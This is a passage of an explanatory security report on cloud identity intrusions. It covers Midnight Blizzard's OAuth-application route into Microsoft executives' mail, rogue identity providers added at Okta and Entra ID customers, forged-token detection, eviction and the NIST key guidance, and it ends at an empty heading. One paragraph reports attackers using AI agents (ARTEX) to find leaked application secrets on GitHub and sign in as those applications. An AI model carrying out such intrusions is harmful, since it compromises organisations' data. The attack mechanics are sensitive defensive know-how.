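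When an application signs in on its own, nobody is there to approve a second-factor prompt, so anyone with a copy of its secret or certificate can sign in as the application. An application can also have several credentials at once, so that engineers can replace one without interrupting the service. An attacker who gains the right to manage the application can add a credential while the original keeps working, so no outage alerts the owner. The attacker can then keep access even after losing the account they first broke into, which Microsoft gives as one reason why groups like Midnight Blizzard misuse OAuth applications.

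Another feature relevant to the intrusion at Microsoft is that an application registered in one tenant, its home tenant, can also work in others. When someone in another tenant consents to the application, Entra ID creates a local entry for it there, called a service principal, which holds that tenant's grants. The application's credentials can stay in the home tenant, so whoever controls the application there can use everything the other tenant has granted it, however carefully that tenant protects its own accounts.

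### From a test account to the executives' mail

Microsoft (2024) disclosed the intrusion on 19 January 2024, a week after detecting it, and published a longer technical account on 25 January. According to that longer account, the intruders did the following:

1. They tried common passwords against a small number of accounts, with few attempts on each to avoid locking them. One guess opened an account in an old test tenant that did not have multi-factor authentication.
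2. They used this foothold to find and take over an old test application, which had "elevated access to the Microsoft corporate environment".
3. They created more OAuth applications of their own.
4. They created a new user account, and used it to consent to these applications in the corporate environment.
5. They used the test application to give the new applications a role in Exchange Online that opens mailboxes.
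6. They signed in to Exchange Online as the new applications and collected mail.

The group connected to the test tenant and later to Exchange Online through residential proxies, which relay traffic through a vast number of internet addresses that legitimate users also have. The addresses changed too quickly for a list of known bad ones to have been much use. Spreading a few password guesses over many household connections also makes the failures look like ordinary typing mistakes.

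The guessing began in late November 2023, so the group had up to about seven weeks before Microsoft noticed. It read what Microsoft called "a very small percentage" of corporate mail accounts, including those of senior executives and staff in the cybersecurity and legal teams. The group was at first looking for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard itself.

The intruders passed a check designed for a person only once, by guessing a password. Multi-factor authentication would probably have stopped them there, and Microsoft says its current rules would require it on a new tenant of that kind. After that they worked mostly through applications, which don't need a second factor to sign in. They forged no tokens. Microsoft said the attack did not result from a vulnerability in its products, which is fair if "vulnerability" means a coding error, since Entra ID and Exchange Online seem to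 have worked as designed. But Microsoft, as a customer of its own products, had left in place a grant that connected a poorly protected test tenant to its executives' mail.

### How the test application got its access

An account in a test tenant should have no way into the corporate tenant. Microsoft has not listed the test application's permissions or explained who gave it access, when, or why. It also has not said how the intruders got from the guessed account to control of the application. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Microsoft had left out the application's name, the password, and how many attempts it took to guess it.

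Outside analysts have tried to fill the gap by working backwards from what the intruders did. Two of the more detailed attempts are Robbins (2024), *Microsoft Breach*, and Wiz's *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment*. Andy Robbins, of the security company SpecterOps, helped create a well-known tool for mapping who can take control of what in a Microsoft network. Both reconstructions start from an application that was registered in the test tenant and also had an entry in the corporate tenant, where an administrator had once given it powerful permissions. Both also suppose that the intruders added their own credential to the application.

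They disagree about which permissions it held. Wiz matched each of the intruders' actions to the permission it would need, and arrived at four:

- creating users;
- giving users administrator roles;
- creating applications;
- granting permissions to applications.

In this version, the intruders made their new user an administrator, and that user approved the mailbox access. Robbins thinks the last permission was probably enough, because an application that can grant permissions can give itself others without going through the consent process. In that case, the new user needed no special rights, since any user could consent to an application that asked for nothing sensitive.

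Robbins's version fits Microsoft's account better than Wiz's does. Microsoft wrote that the intruders used the test application to grant the mailbox role, so they did not need an administrator's consent for that role. Robbins's version also assumes one excessive permission, while Wiz's assumes four. Robbins acknowledged that this version is still a guess, and Wiz wrote that significant pieces of the story were missing.

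If the test application could grant itself the mailbox role, the intruders did not seem to need the new user and applications. Robbins suggested to The Stack that they created these as a way back in if they lost the test application, and to draw less attention to it while they copied mail.

Under either reconstruction, the intruders could have taken full control of Microsoft's corporate tenant. The "very small percentage" refers to the mailboxes they opened, but the role they had given themselves would have let them open every mailbox. As with Storm-0558, the number of victims is a poor guide to how far the access reached. Microsoft has neither confirmed nor denied that the intruders had this much power, and has not reported that they used it for anything except mail at this stage.

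An administrator may have approved the grant because engineers testing a product needed broad access for a few days, then left it in place. Nobody outside Microsoft can confirm this, but it would be an easy mistake to make, because a grant normally lasts until somebody removes it, while an access token expires after an hour or so.

### Source code and customers' secrets

In January, Microsoft said it had no evidence that the group had reached customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. On 8 March 2024, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from the stolen mail to get into other systems, and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft still had no evidence that the systems it hosts for customers had been compromised. The March update does not mention AI systems. Microsoft put similar information in an amended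 filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission the same day, according to RCPmag (2024).

The mailboxes were useful to the group because, as Microsoft found, customers and its own staff had shared secrets in the stolen emails. Tenable relayed an Associated Press report that the stolen material included passwords, certificates and authentication keys. Microsoft also found that the group had increased parts of its attack, including password guessing, by as much as ten times between January and February. The bad grant over mail had given the group valid credentials for other systems, and removing the grant did not revoke them.

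The US government acted on this in April 2024. CISA's *ED 24-02*, an emergency directive to civilian federal agencies, confirmed that the group had taken correspondence between agencies and Microsoft and called this "a grave and unacceptable risk". Microsoft agreed to identify the emails that contained secrets. Affected agencies then had to:

- replace any credential known or suspected to be compromised at once;
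- by 30 April, reset the credentials of associated applications, deactivate applications they no longer used, and review records of sign-ins and of tokens issued;
- by the same date, find the full content of the stolen correspondence and assess its effect.

The directive's order to deactivate disused applications most directly addresses the original mistake, since the group got into Microsoft's mail through an old test application. The directive did not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or national security systems.

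### Other victims and Alex Stamos's criticism

Microsoft wrote in January that it had begun notifying other organisations targeted by the same group. One known victim is Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). The group got into HPE's cloud email and took files from SharePoint, according to a company filing described in ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems*. BornCity's *Microsoft confirms* dates the start of that intrusion to May 2023, six months before the password guessing at Microsoft.

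Alex Stamos, then at the security company SentinelOne, took Microsoft's notice as an admission. He argued in *Microsoft's Dangerous Addiction To Security Revenue* that the techniques work only on Microsoft's cloud identity and mail services, so other customers must have fallen to the same weaknesses. He added that a Washington Post reporter had several sources for at least ten breached companies. That number is plausible, but his inference that other customers were breached the same way is weaker. Microsoft says the group also relies on supply-chain attacks, stolen credentials and abuse of service providers, and neither ITPro nor BornCity links the HPE intrusion to an OAuth application.

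Stamos also made three complaints about Microsoft's account, and disclosed that SentinelOne competes with some of the products concerned:

- Calling the test tenant "legacy" was "a dodge", because its settings had still allowed access to production systems a few weeks earlier.
- Entra ID is too complex for administrators to see which accounts and applications can control which others.
- Microsoft's advice to potential victims recommended extra security products that it sells, which Stamos called morally indefensible.

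The complaint about "legacy" is the strongest. Microsoft's own account confirms that the test application had live access to the corporate environment, and in January the company promised to apply its current standards to its old systems even where that caused disruption. The complaint about complexity also has independent support. In early 2024, when Robbins wrote instructions for finding dangerous applications, the administration page listed which applications had permissions in Microsoft's main programming interface but did not name the permissions. Administrators had to inspect the page with web developer tools to find them. The complaint about selling products is partly fair. Some of Microsoft's advice required no purchase, such as removing mailbox permissions that applications no longer needed, but Microsoft pointed customers who wanted its help detecting this kind of attack to its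 security products.

Stamos also wrote that the attack was within the normal abilities of ransomware gangs. Gangs had already begun to abuse the trusted list, the other record that relying parties depend on.

### Adding an identity provider

In summer 2023, callers posing as employees persuaded the IT help desks of several American customers of Okta, a cloud identity provider, to reset the multi-factor authentication of senior administrators. According to Okta's *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023), the callers either already had the administrators' passwords or could interfere with how the companies' own directories checked them. Once the second factor was reset, they could sign in.

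They then added a second identity provider, which they controlled, to the victim's trusted list. This uses a legitimate feature called inbound federation, in which one identity provider accepts sign-ins that another has checked. Companies use it after mergers to give the acquired firm's staff access to the parent's applications before the two directories are combined. The attackers gave an account in their own identity provider the user name of a real employee at the victim. When they signed in to it, the victim's identity provider let them into that employee's applications. Only Okta's highest administrator roles can add an identity provider unless a customer delegates that right, which is why the attackers had targeted senior administrators.

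Matthews (2023), in *Okta cross-tenant impersonation*, links this technique to the ransomware attack on the casino company MGM Resorts later that summer. Matthews works for the security company Expel, which built alerts for the technique.

Storm-0501, a criminal group that has attacked American schools and hospitals, has used the same approach against Entra ID. Microsoft (2024) reported that the group left itself persistent access to victims' systems, and Microsoft (2025) gives the fullest account of how it does so. The victim in that account was a large company with several subsidiaries and multiple Entra ID tenants. After taking over one subsidiary's Windows network, Storm-0501 tried to sign in to the cloud as several privileged users, but multi-factor authentication and the company's sign-in rules blocked every attempt.

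The group moved to another part of the company and found an account there that no person used. It had the Global Administrator role and no second factor registered. The account came from the company's own Windows network, so when the intruders changed its password there, the company's synchronisation software copied the new password to the cloud. When they signed in, Entra ID required them to register a second factor, and they registered one of their own. Administrators also had to connect from a company machine of a particular type, so the intruders tried one machine after another until they found one that qualified.

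With full control of the victim's tenant, Storm-0501 immediately registered its own Entra ID tenant there as a trusted identity provider and supplied a certificate it had made. It could then create SAML assertions for almost any user in the victim's tenant and act with that user's roles. It copied the company's cloud data, deleted much of the original along with the backups, and used one of the compromised accounts to demand a ransom over Microsoft Teams.

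Microsoft's report is good evidence for multi-factor authentication, which blocked Storm-0501 until the group found an account without it. Like the test application at Microsoft, that account did not belong to a person and was monitored too little for the power it had. Storm-0501 already had complete control when it added the identity provider, which gave the group a way to return and impersonate other people after the company reset the administrator's password.

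### How this differs from a stolen key

The SolarWinds attackers stole federation keys, but they also added credentials to existing applications and, in some cases, added new trusted issuers. The NSA's December 2020 advisory described adding credentials as a separate technique from forging assertions. The attackers used a compromised Global Administrator account to give a cloud application a new credential, then signed in as the application and collected data, often email. An application that could already read mail was ideal because the attackers did not have to create a suspicious new grant. The US government attributes the SolarWinds campaign to the same Russian service as Midnight Blizzard, so the takeover of the test application at Microsoft three years later looks like an established habit.

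| | Stolen signing key | Added identity provider | Added application credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs the token | The attacker, with the victim's key | The attacker's identity provider, with its own key | The victim's identity provider |
| What the attacker must be able to do | Read the key | Change the trusted list, usually as a top administrator | Manage the application |
| Who the attacker can act as | Any user the victim's identity provider can vouch for, at every relying party that trusts it | Almost any user, in the tenant whose list changed | The application, within its grants |
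| What changes in the victim's settings | Nothing | A new trusted issuer | A new credential on an existing application |

An attacker must already have an administrator's account in the cloud tenant to add a trusted identity provider, but may be able to steal the AD FS signing key without one. SlashID, an identity-security company, judges forged tokens much harder to detect than a rogue identity provider.

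Descriptions of real attacks often blur this distinction. SlashID classifies both the MGM and SolarWinds attacks as token forgery, although according to Matthews the MGM attackers added an identity provider. Storm-0501's federated domain would fit MITRE's broad definition of forged credentials, but MITRE classifies it as modification of trust. This may be one reason SolarWinds is the only example in MITRE's list of forged SAML tokens.

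### Which users an identity provider may vouch for

Entra ID used to give trusted identity providers more power than most customers probably realised. Suppose a company owns two subsidiaries, each with its own AD FS server, and one Entra ID tenant trusts both servers. Each employee has a permanent identifier that links their internal network account to their cloud account. When a token arrived, Entra ID checked the signature and used the identifier to find the cloud account, but it did not necessarily check that the account belonged to the subsidiary whose server had issued the token.

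Someone who controlled B's server could therefore create an account there with the identifier of A's finance director, sign in at B, and get into the director's cloud account without their password or second factor. Microsoft's documentation, *Strengthen federated sign-in security* (2026), describes an attack of this kind, which exploits the same gap as in the earlier hospital example.

Microsoft now blocks such sign-ins by default. Entra ID rejects a sign-in if the identity provider's domain differs from the domain in the user's sign-in name. Customers previously had to turn this check on. According to Microsoft's *MC1303719* (2026), it has applied to federated domains added since December 2025, and Microsoft planned to extend it to older ones by the end of August 2026. Some administrators can still turn it off, and companies in the middle of a merger are the most likely to want to, but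 Microsoft strongly discourages it.

The check helps most against an attacker who has stolen one subsidiary's signing key but has no administrator rights in the tenant, because it limits the forged assertions to that subsidiary's users. It should also hinder Storm-0501's method, which used the same permanent identifier to impersonate people across the tenant. However, Storm-0501 was a Global Administrator when it added its identity provider, and an intruder with that role could presumably relax the check first, though this would leave another change for the victim to find.

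### Application credentials in 2026

Attackers have particularly targeted application credentials this year. In October 2026, attackers used a ConnectWise credential to sign in to 173 organisations' Microsoft 365 tenants, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Compromised ConnectWise Credential to Sign In to 173 Microsoft 365* (2026). ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, firms that run other companies' IT, and the credential was for its cloud backup product. The attackers had compromised it inside ConnectWise's own infrastructure, according to Decipher's *Ongoing Microsoft 365 Campaign Abuses ConnectWise App* (2026). They abused a client assertion, a short signed statement that an application uses to prove its identity, and so avoided the checks a user would face.

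The customers' grants were not obviously bad, since a backup product must be able to read whatever it backs up. The problem was the ConnectWise credential behind them, which the customers neither held nor could replace. Storm-0558's victims likewise had no control over Microsoft's signing key, although the ConnectWise credential could reach only tenants that had accepted the application. The 173 tenants had unauthorised sign-ins, but the attackers did not necessarily take data from all of them.

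Microsoft attributed the campaign to a group it calls Storm-0940 and described it as the work of a nation state. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that the group sped up the compromise with ARTEX, a framework that has AI agents carry out hacking tasks. Two weeks later, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described attackers using ARTEX to search GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for OAuth application secrets left in the code by accident. The AI agents then signed in as the applications and carried out further actions inside the organisations that owned them. Attackers could already find exposed secrets and use them to impersonate applications, but agents let them search far more code and act on each find far sooner than they could by hand.

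Service providers remain attractive targets because each has access to many clients. *Attacker abuses Microsoft Entra ID to target downstream MSP clients* (Jones, 2026), published in November, describes a campaign that used valid credentials to reach organisations in various sectors through the firms that manage their IT.

The same approach failed in an earlier case. In May, Microsoft (2026) described a group, Storm-2949, that apparently posed as IT support and persuaded employees, including IT staff and senior leaders, to approve multi-factor prompts during a password reset. The group then took over their accounts. It tried to add a credential to one of the organisation's applications so that it could return without those accounts, but the account it was using lacked permission to manage the application. Later it tried to read stored secrets using a virtual machine's identity, which also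 failed because the machine had not been granted access to them.

Despite those two refusals, the group reached a vault of secrets for the organisation's production systems, because one of the compromised users had the Owner role over it. Within four minutes the group had changed the vault's access settings and read dozens of the secrets. Microsoft believes these included the credentials for the application the group most wanted, from which it then took data.

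## Detecting a forged token and ending its use

A relying party cannot detect a well-made forged token by checking its signature, because the forger signed it with the real key. Defenders have to compare the token, or the session it opens, with something the forger doesn't control. In principle they could also detect the key's theft, but AD FS gave administrators no warning of that by default, and Microsoft has no record of how its consumer key was stolen.

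### Signs that a token is forged

An identity provider can keep a record of every token it issues. When an employee signs in through AD FS, the domain controller logs a Kerberos ticket, AD FS logs the assertion, and the cloud service logs the sign-in. A forged assertion leaves only the cloud service's entry. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Forged SAML Tokens* recommends looking for cloud sign-ins that have no matching record at the identity provider. In AWS, the equivalent sign is that somebody assumes a role without a matching assertion in the identity provider's logs.

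This is the most dependable sign, because a forger can't make up for a missing record by choosing better claims. It also separates forged tokens from stolen ones, since the identity provider did issue a stolen token and should have a record of it. The comparison can still fail in several ways:

- Administrators may not have turned on advanced auditing in AD FS, as MITRE advises, or may not have kept both logs long enough to compare them.
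- An intruder who controls the AD FS server may be able to delete or invent entries, unless the organisation copies each one to another system at once.
- An outside service sees only its own log, so it needs the identity provider's help.
- An attacker who abuses a grant, as Midnight Blizzard did, gets a genuine token with a genuine record.

The contents of a token may also look wrong. MITRE suggests looking for a lifetime of more than an hour, claims that don't fit the user's profile, sign-ins with no evidence of a second factor, and a single assertion identifier that appears in distant places at the same time. These checks catch careless forgers, but a careful one can copy the lifetime and claims of a genuine assertion.

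Comparing the issuer and its certificate with an approved list is harder to evade, but it only exposes an added identity provider, which signs with its own certificate. It misses a stolen key, whose certificate is already on the list. Storm-0558 was an exception because it used a consumer key to get into work mail, so every token it forged for a work account was signed with the wrong kind of key. Microsoft called this an obvious indicator, but nobody looked for it until a customer complained. Microsoft then used it to find all the requests that followed the pattern.

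According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, some cloud companies add proprietary data to the tokens they generate, so that their services can recognise a token that came from somewhere else even if its signature verifies. The Board thought Microsoft could probably have stopped or detected Storm-0558 by itself with an alert for tokens that its own software would not have produced.

The Board also warned that an attacker might notice the mark and reproduce it. Anyone with an account receives genuine tokens and can study them. A mark calculated with a second secret would be harder to copy, but the company would have another secret to protect. Outside relying parties could not check a mark that the company keeps secret. For the company's own services, a database of every token issued would detect forgeries more reliably.

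The last sign is what the session does once it is open. An intruder usually wants to read data, and may use a different program from the account's owner or read larger amounts. After the Storm-0558 intrusion, CISA tested how easily this activity could be detected. It couldn't forge a token without the key, so it generated its own tokens and downloaded mail through the interface the group had used. Microsoft noticed the test. CISA concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in the mailbox access log.

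Monitoring behaviour works against stolen tokens and bad grants as well as forgeries, but it requires a good picture of normal activity, and a patient intruder can stay close to that. Storm-0558 sometimes connected through servers near its targets, and Microsoft describes the group as keenly aware of the targets' logging policies. Midnight Blizzard used residential proxies to hide, but Microsoft says these are more likely to trigger alerts about unusual sign-ins because the user appears to connect from too many places.

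### How each intrusion came to light

None of the three discoveries began with a faulty token.

| Campaign | Who found it | What gave it away | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | FireEye, late November 2020 | An employee's account had registered a second phone | "Several months" at FireEye; the first poisoned update came out about eight months earlier |
| Storm-0558 | The State Department, 15–16 June 2023 | An unexpected application was reading mail | At least a month |
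| Midnight Blizzard | Microsoft, 12 January 2024 | Activity in mail-access logs | Up to about seven weeks |

Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, described the first of these to the House of Representatives. FireEye received an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive sign-in codes. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, but staff checked and found that the employee had not registered the phone. More than 100 people then worked almost around the clock on the intrusion. After exhausting nearly every other lead on how the intruders got in, they took apart the company's SolarWinds software and found the backdoor. They told SolarWinds on 12 December, and the next day FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) made the campaign public.

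By then the intruders had been in FireEye's network for months but had rarely been active. According to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for 'several months' in FireEye's network*, Mandia told the Senate that the intruders would spend three hours on the systems one day and then stay away for a week. The alert that exposed them is poor evidence that a company would notice Golden SAML, because an intruder who used only forged assertions would not need to register a phone. Mandia said the other victims did not know of the intrusion until law enforcement or a business partner such as FireEye or Microsoft told them.

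The State Department was better prepared. It had access to a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records when a program opens items in a mailbox. Over three years of dealing with unusual access to its mail, the department's security staff had used the log to list every application that accessed its mailboxes and learn how each normally behaved. They then wrote rules, including one known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when something departed from the pattern.

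The staff noticed anomalies on 15 June 2023, and Big Yellow Taxi raised several alerts the next day. An application that did not normally read mail in the department's systems was doing so. The staff rated this a moderate event because the rule had given false alarms before and the activity could have been innocent, but they reported it to Microsoft the same day. According to CISA and FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), the two agencies knew of no other audit log that would have revealed the activity.

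Microsoft took another ten days to find out what was happening. It first assumed that the group had stolen genuine tokens, probably with malware on the victims' devices. On Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, and learned nothing from them. Microsoft's analysts dropped the theory when they saw that the credentials used inside Exchange Online matched no tokens in the logs of Entra ID, then called Azure AD. They next suspected a stolen organisational key, and later found that it was a consumer key.

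There was no missing record to find in the Midnight Blizzard case. Microsoft traced the group through its audit logs and through activity on Exchange Web Services, an interface that programs use to read mail, and says its long experience of the group helped. Its advice to other customers focuses on what applications do and how they have changed. For example, it recommends an alert when an application reads far more mail within a few days of receiving a new credential, and another when any application receives the role that gives access to every mailbox. The second should be easier to act on, because few applications need that role. The first would be less useful for backup products, which routinely have to read a lot of mail.

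### Logs that the victims did not have

The State Department could write its rule only because it had bought Microsoft's G5 licence for government agencies, which included MailItemsAccessed as a premium feature. Few if any other victims had that licence. After the discovery, Microsoft turned on the fuller logging for the victims it had identified, but it could not give them earlier entries because it had not collected that data for customers without the licence.

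The Commerce Department, which learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June, therefore could not see what the group had already done in its mailboxes. Microsoft said some of its information came from internal logs that customers did not have. Commerce asked for these logs and received portions of its audit records and a list of internet addresses to search for. The Board found that the gaps prevented the department from making a complete assessment.

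The British victims also lacked the premium log, so when Microsoft said that the group had been active earlier, the NCSC had no detailed record of mailbox access to check this against. In its first public statement, on 11 July, Microsoft (2023) wrote that, according to its investigations, any customer it had not contacted was unaffected. Customers with the log could check this themselves, but most had to rely on Microsoft's statement, and Microsoft had already added to its first list of British victims.

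Microsoft's own records were also limited. It based its start date of 15 May 2023 on logs that it normally kept for 30 days, and that date is almost exactly a month before the State Department's report. An intrusion that began in April could look the same in those logs. Microsoft's list of the group's servers gives the date some support, independent of the mail logs, because the servers used to present the tokens first appear on 15 May. But the list also includes proxy servers that the group had used since 9 March. The proxies may have served another purpose at first, so they don't show that the group was already reading mail, though an earlier start remains possible.

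Official advice asks for much longer retention:

- **Federal agencies** must keep Microsoft audit logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in slower storage.
- **Cloud providers** should keep customers' access logs for at least six months by default and charge nothing extra for them, according to the Board.
- **Logs about signing keys** should cover the whole time that a key is in active use and at least two years after it expires. The Board suggests ten years or more for some valuable logs.

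The retention rule for signing-key records depends on what counts as expiry. The certificate for Microsoft's stolen key expired in April 2021, so a company that counted two years from that date could have deleted the records in April 2023, two months before the State Department noticed the intrusion. The two-year period needs to start when relying parties stop accepting the key.

Microsoft stopped charging for the fuller logging in July 2023, after criticism from lawmakers, according to CIO Dive. But the Board heard that few organisations with MailItemsAccessed data had analysed it in detail, because there is so much of it, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. Mail access logs also do not cover other data. For example, customers had no record of the directory reads that the Entra ID flaw of 2025 made possible.

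### Ending the access

Changing a password does not stop an attacker who forges tokens, but victims may still receive advice to do so. Microsoft first contacted Congressman Don Bacon with an email asking him to change his password. He thought the email looked fraudulent, so he ignored its link and changed the password directly. About a month later, the FBI told him that his devices were secure and that the intrusion came from a compromise at Microsoft. Other victims dismissed Microsoft's notices as spam, and the FBI decided to notify every account owner it had identified.

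Replacing the signing key stops the forgery once relying parties no longer accept the old key. The thief may still have some access, because a relying party often checks a token once and then issues its own credential for the rest of the session, as Exchange Online did. Services also cache public keys and the results of earlier checks, and may keep using them after the identity provider has withdrawn the key.

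Microsoft therefore had to act in several places in June and July 2023. Its account and the Board's describe mostly the same measures but give different dates.

| Date | Microsoft's account | The Board's account |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June | | Microsoft invalidates the stolen key |
| 26 June | The mail service stops renewing access on the strength of tokens it issued itself | Microsoft discovers that the group is signing tokens with the key |
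| 27 June | The mail service blocks tokens signed with the key | Microsoft believes it knows the technique, and clears stored data in other systems to cancel credentials derived from the key |
| 29 June | Microsoft finishes replacing the key, and revokes all consumer signing keys valid at the time | |
| 3 July | Microsoft blocks the key for all affected consumer accounts, so that tokens already made stop working | Remediation ends |

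The Board's order of events is hard to explain, since Microsoft would have had to invalidate the key two days before it knew that anyone was misusing it. The Board does not comment on this, and elsewhere it says that Microsoft identified the key and then revoked it. One of the two sources it cites for 24 June is Microsoft's analysis, which lists no measure on that day. Wiz's archived copies of the public key lists still include the key on 27 June. Microsoft's later dates are probably right for the key as a whole, although Microsoft may have taken a narrower measure on 24 June.

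Victims need these dates to work out which days' mail the group could have read. The State Department found that the group had accessed six more of its accounts between 21 and 24 June, after the department had reported the intrusion. Owners of personal accounts may have been exposed for longer, because Microsoft did not block tokens already made for those accounts until 3 July. On 28 and 29 June the group set up four new servers for presenting tokens, and it had shut down the last of them by 4 July. During that time it may still have been reading personal mail, or only trying to make new tokens work.

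The sessions were difficult to trace because customers' logs did not show which tokens had come from which. The Board recommends that cloud companies link all the tokens derived from a single sign-in and show the link in those logs. An investigator who found one bad token could then find the rest and cancel them together.

An organisation that runs AD FS has to replace its own key. MITRE advises replacing the signing certificate twice in rapid succession. AD FS can keep a second certificate alongside the current one so that a routine change doesn't interrupt sign-ins, so relying parties may still accept the stolen certificate until the second replacement removes it. Sign-ins will then fail at any relying party that has not yet received the new public key, and administrators may have to update some of them by hand. They also have to end the sessions the intruder has already opened, because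 a cloud service does not check the assertion again each time someone opens a message.

Replacing the key achieves little while the intruder can still copy the new one. Closing the original way in is not enough either. FireEye, Microsoft and GoDaddy, an internet domain company, used a kill switch in the SolarWinds backdoor's code to stop it from running, but Mandia told the House that this did not remove intruders from networks they had already entered.

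CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) was written for federal agencies where the attackers had gone further than the poisoned update. Agencies first had to work out which systems trusted which identity providers, and to search their cloud tenants for new application credentials and changes to federation settings. They then had to carry out the eviction in a fixed order:

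1. Disconnect the network from the internet, for three to five days in all.
2. Reset the account that protects Kerberos tickets twice, and start the second reset only after the first has finished.
3. Remove known malware and check the network equipment that SolarWinds managed.
4. Cancel any second-factor devices that nobody can account for, such as the phone at FireEye.
5. Rebuild the affected machines and regain control of the Windows directory and AD FS.
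6. Replace all secrets, including those that generate second-factor codes.

If an agency found that the attackers had abused SAML, CISA told it to treat everything within the same trust boundary as compromised, because repairing individual accounts and servers would probably leave the attackers in place. In many cases a complete rebuild was the safest course.

The instruction was almost as strict for agencies that were unsure. If an agency in this group could not confirm that all activity using its credentials was harmless, it had to act as if the attackers held the most powerful credentials on its SolarWinds server. An agency with poor logs could therefore have to do the full clean-up even if the attackers had done very little.

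## Limiting what a stolen key or grant can reach

Rebuilding a network because one signing key was copied is expensive. Cloud companies and their customers can avoid much of that expense by preparing, so that a thief cannot copy the key, cannot use it for long, or can open very little with it. They also have to prepare for intruders like Midnight Blizzard, who steal no signing key but use a grant that somebody forgot to revoke.

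### The NIST guidance, draft and final

On 15 September 2026, NIST (2026) published the final version of the token guidance that Galluzzo and Regenscheid had drafted in December 2025. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* that nearly 250 public comments shaped the text and that companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle contributed.

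The guidance is voluntary, but Galluzzo and Regenscheid noted in the draft that government policy or a contract can make it binding. The draft uses "must" for what an organisation has to do to claim that it conforms.

US agencies rate each of their systems low, moderate or high by how much harm a breach would do. Mascellino reports the final figures below.

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final, September 2026 |
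|---|---|---|
| Longest use of a signing key | 30 days for a cloud company's key that serves several tenants; 3 months for one that serves a single tenant; 1 year for an identity provider on the organisation's own premises | 90 days for high-impact systems; 1 year for all others |
| Longest life of an access or identity token | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Protection of the signing key | Dedicated hardware for high-impact systems; some form of hardware isolation for moderate ones | Hardware-backed or isolated storage for moderate and high-impact systems; high-impact systems must also sign inside an isolated environment |

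The limits on how long signing keys can be used changed most. In the draft they depended mainly on how many customers a key served, and in the final text they depend on how sensitive the system is. An agency that runs a high-impact AD FS server now has 90 days instead of a year, and a cloud company whose key serves many tenants has 90 days or a year instead of 30 days. The longer limit for cloud companies is hard to reconcile with the events of 2023, because the key Storm-0558 used was dangerous due to the number of people it served. However, that key was seven years old and would have exceeded the limit in either version.

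### Hardware that holds the key

A hardware security module is a physical device that stores a private key and signs with it internally. The identity provider sends the module a hash of each new token and gets a signature back, so the key never has to be in the provider's memory or files. If the SolarWinds victims had kept their AD FS keys in such modules, the attackers could not have copied the keys and forged assertions elsewhere.

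An intruder who controls the identity provider can still request signatures from the module, because it receives only a hash and cannot check whose name is in the assertion. The intruder has to stay in the network to do this, though, and the module can log each signature, which gives investigators a count to compare with the identity provider's own records. The intruder could sign post-dated assertions before leaving, so the organisation should still replace the key afterwards.

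Galluzzo and Regenscheid also allow cheaper forms of isolation for moderate systems. A secure chip inside an ordinary server resists tampering but is less isolated from the rest of the machine than dedicated hardware. Confidential computing encrypts a program's memory so the host's operating system cannot read it. It can be faster or cheaper than dedicated hardware, but it exposes more to attack.

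None of this protects copies of a key kept outside the hardware. Silver SAML exploits stray copies like these. Organisations make them when several servers share a key and when they back it up in case of disaster. Galluzzo and Regenscheid want those copies encrypted and at least two people involved whenever staff handle a valuable key by hand.

Microsoft's leading hypothesis is that its consumer signing key leaked out of the signing environment. If so, storing the key in a hardware security module that did not allow export would have prevented the theft.

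### Replacing keys often

Rotating a key limits how long a stolen copy works. If an organisation replaces its key every 90 days and a thief copies it on a random day, the copy works for about 45 days on average. It never works for much more than 90, since relying parties accept both the old key and the new one only for a short overlap. With 30-day rotation, the average falls to about 15 days.

Forty-five days is still long enough to do harm, since Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for about six weeks. Rotation is much more effective against an old theft, though it does little against a thief who can return for the next key. If the group copied the consumer key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, any limit in either version of the guidance would have made the key useless long before May 2023.

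Frequent key rotation is practical only when automated, as Microsoft's 2021 outage showed, but some identity providers still leave it to their operators. *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis* (Łaskawiec, 2026) compared Keycloak, an open-source identity provider, with the NIST draft. As of January 2026, automatic rotation of Keycloak's signing keys was still a request in the project's backlog.

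A retired key must also stop working. Galluzzo and Regenscheid advise identity providers to remove it from the published list of public keys and destroy every copy of the private key, including backups. They suggest watching for tokens that reference a retired key, since these indicate a mistake or an attack. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo again advised destroying old keys, describing this as part of the most important thing companies can do.

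### A separate key for each tenant

If Microsoft had signed with a different key for each tenant, and its mail service had accepted each key only for its own tenant, Storm-0558 would have needed 22 keys to read the mail of 22 organisations. The draft guidance requires organisations to limit each key to the smallest reasonable group, such as one customer. According to Mascellino, the final text bars any key that is valid outside a federally authorised environment from signing tokens inside one. That rule addresses the 2023 failure, in which Storm-0558 used a consumer key to read government mail.

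Giving each tenant its own signing key does not help against Golden SAML, because each organisation with its own AD FS server already has its own key. It also makes more work for a cloud company, which has to create, protect and replace far more keys. Every relying party has to check that a token was signed with the key belonging to the tenant it names, or it will accept tokens forged for one tenant with a key stolen from another.

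### What Google, AWS and Oracle did differently

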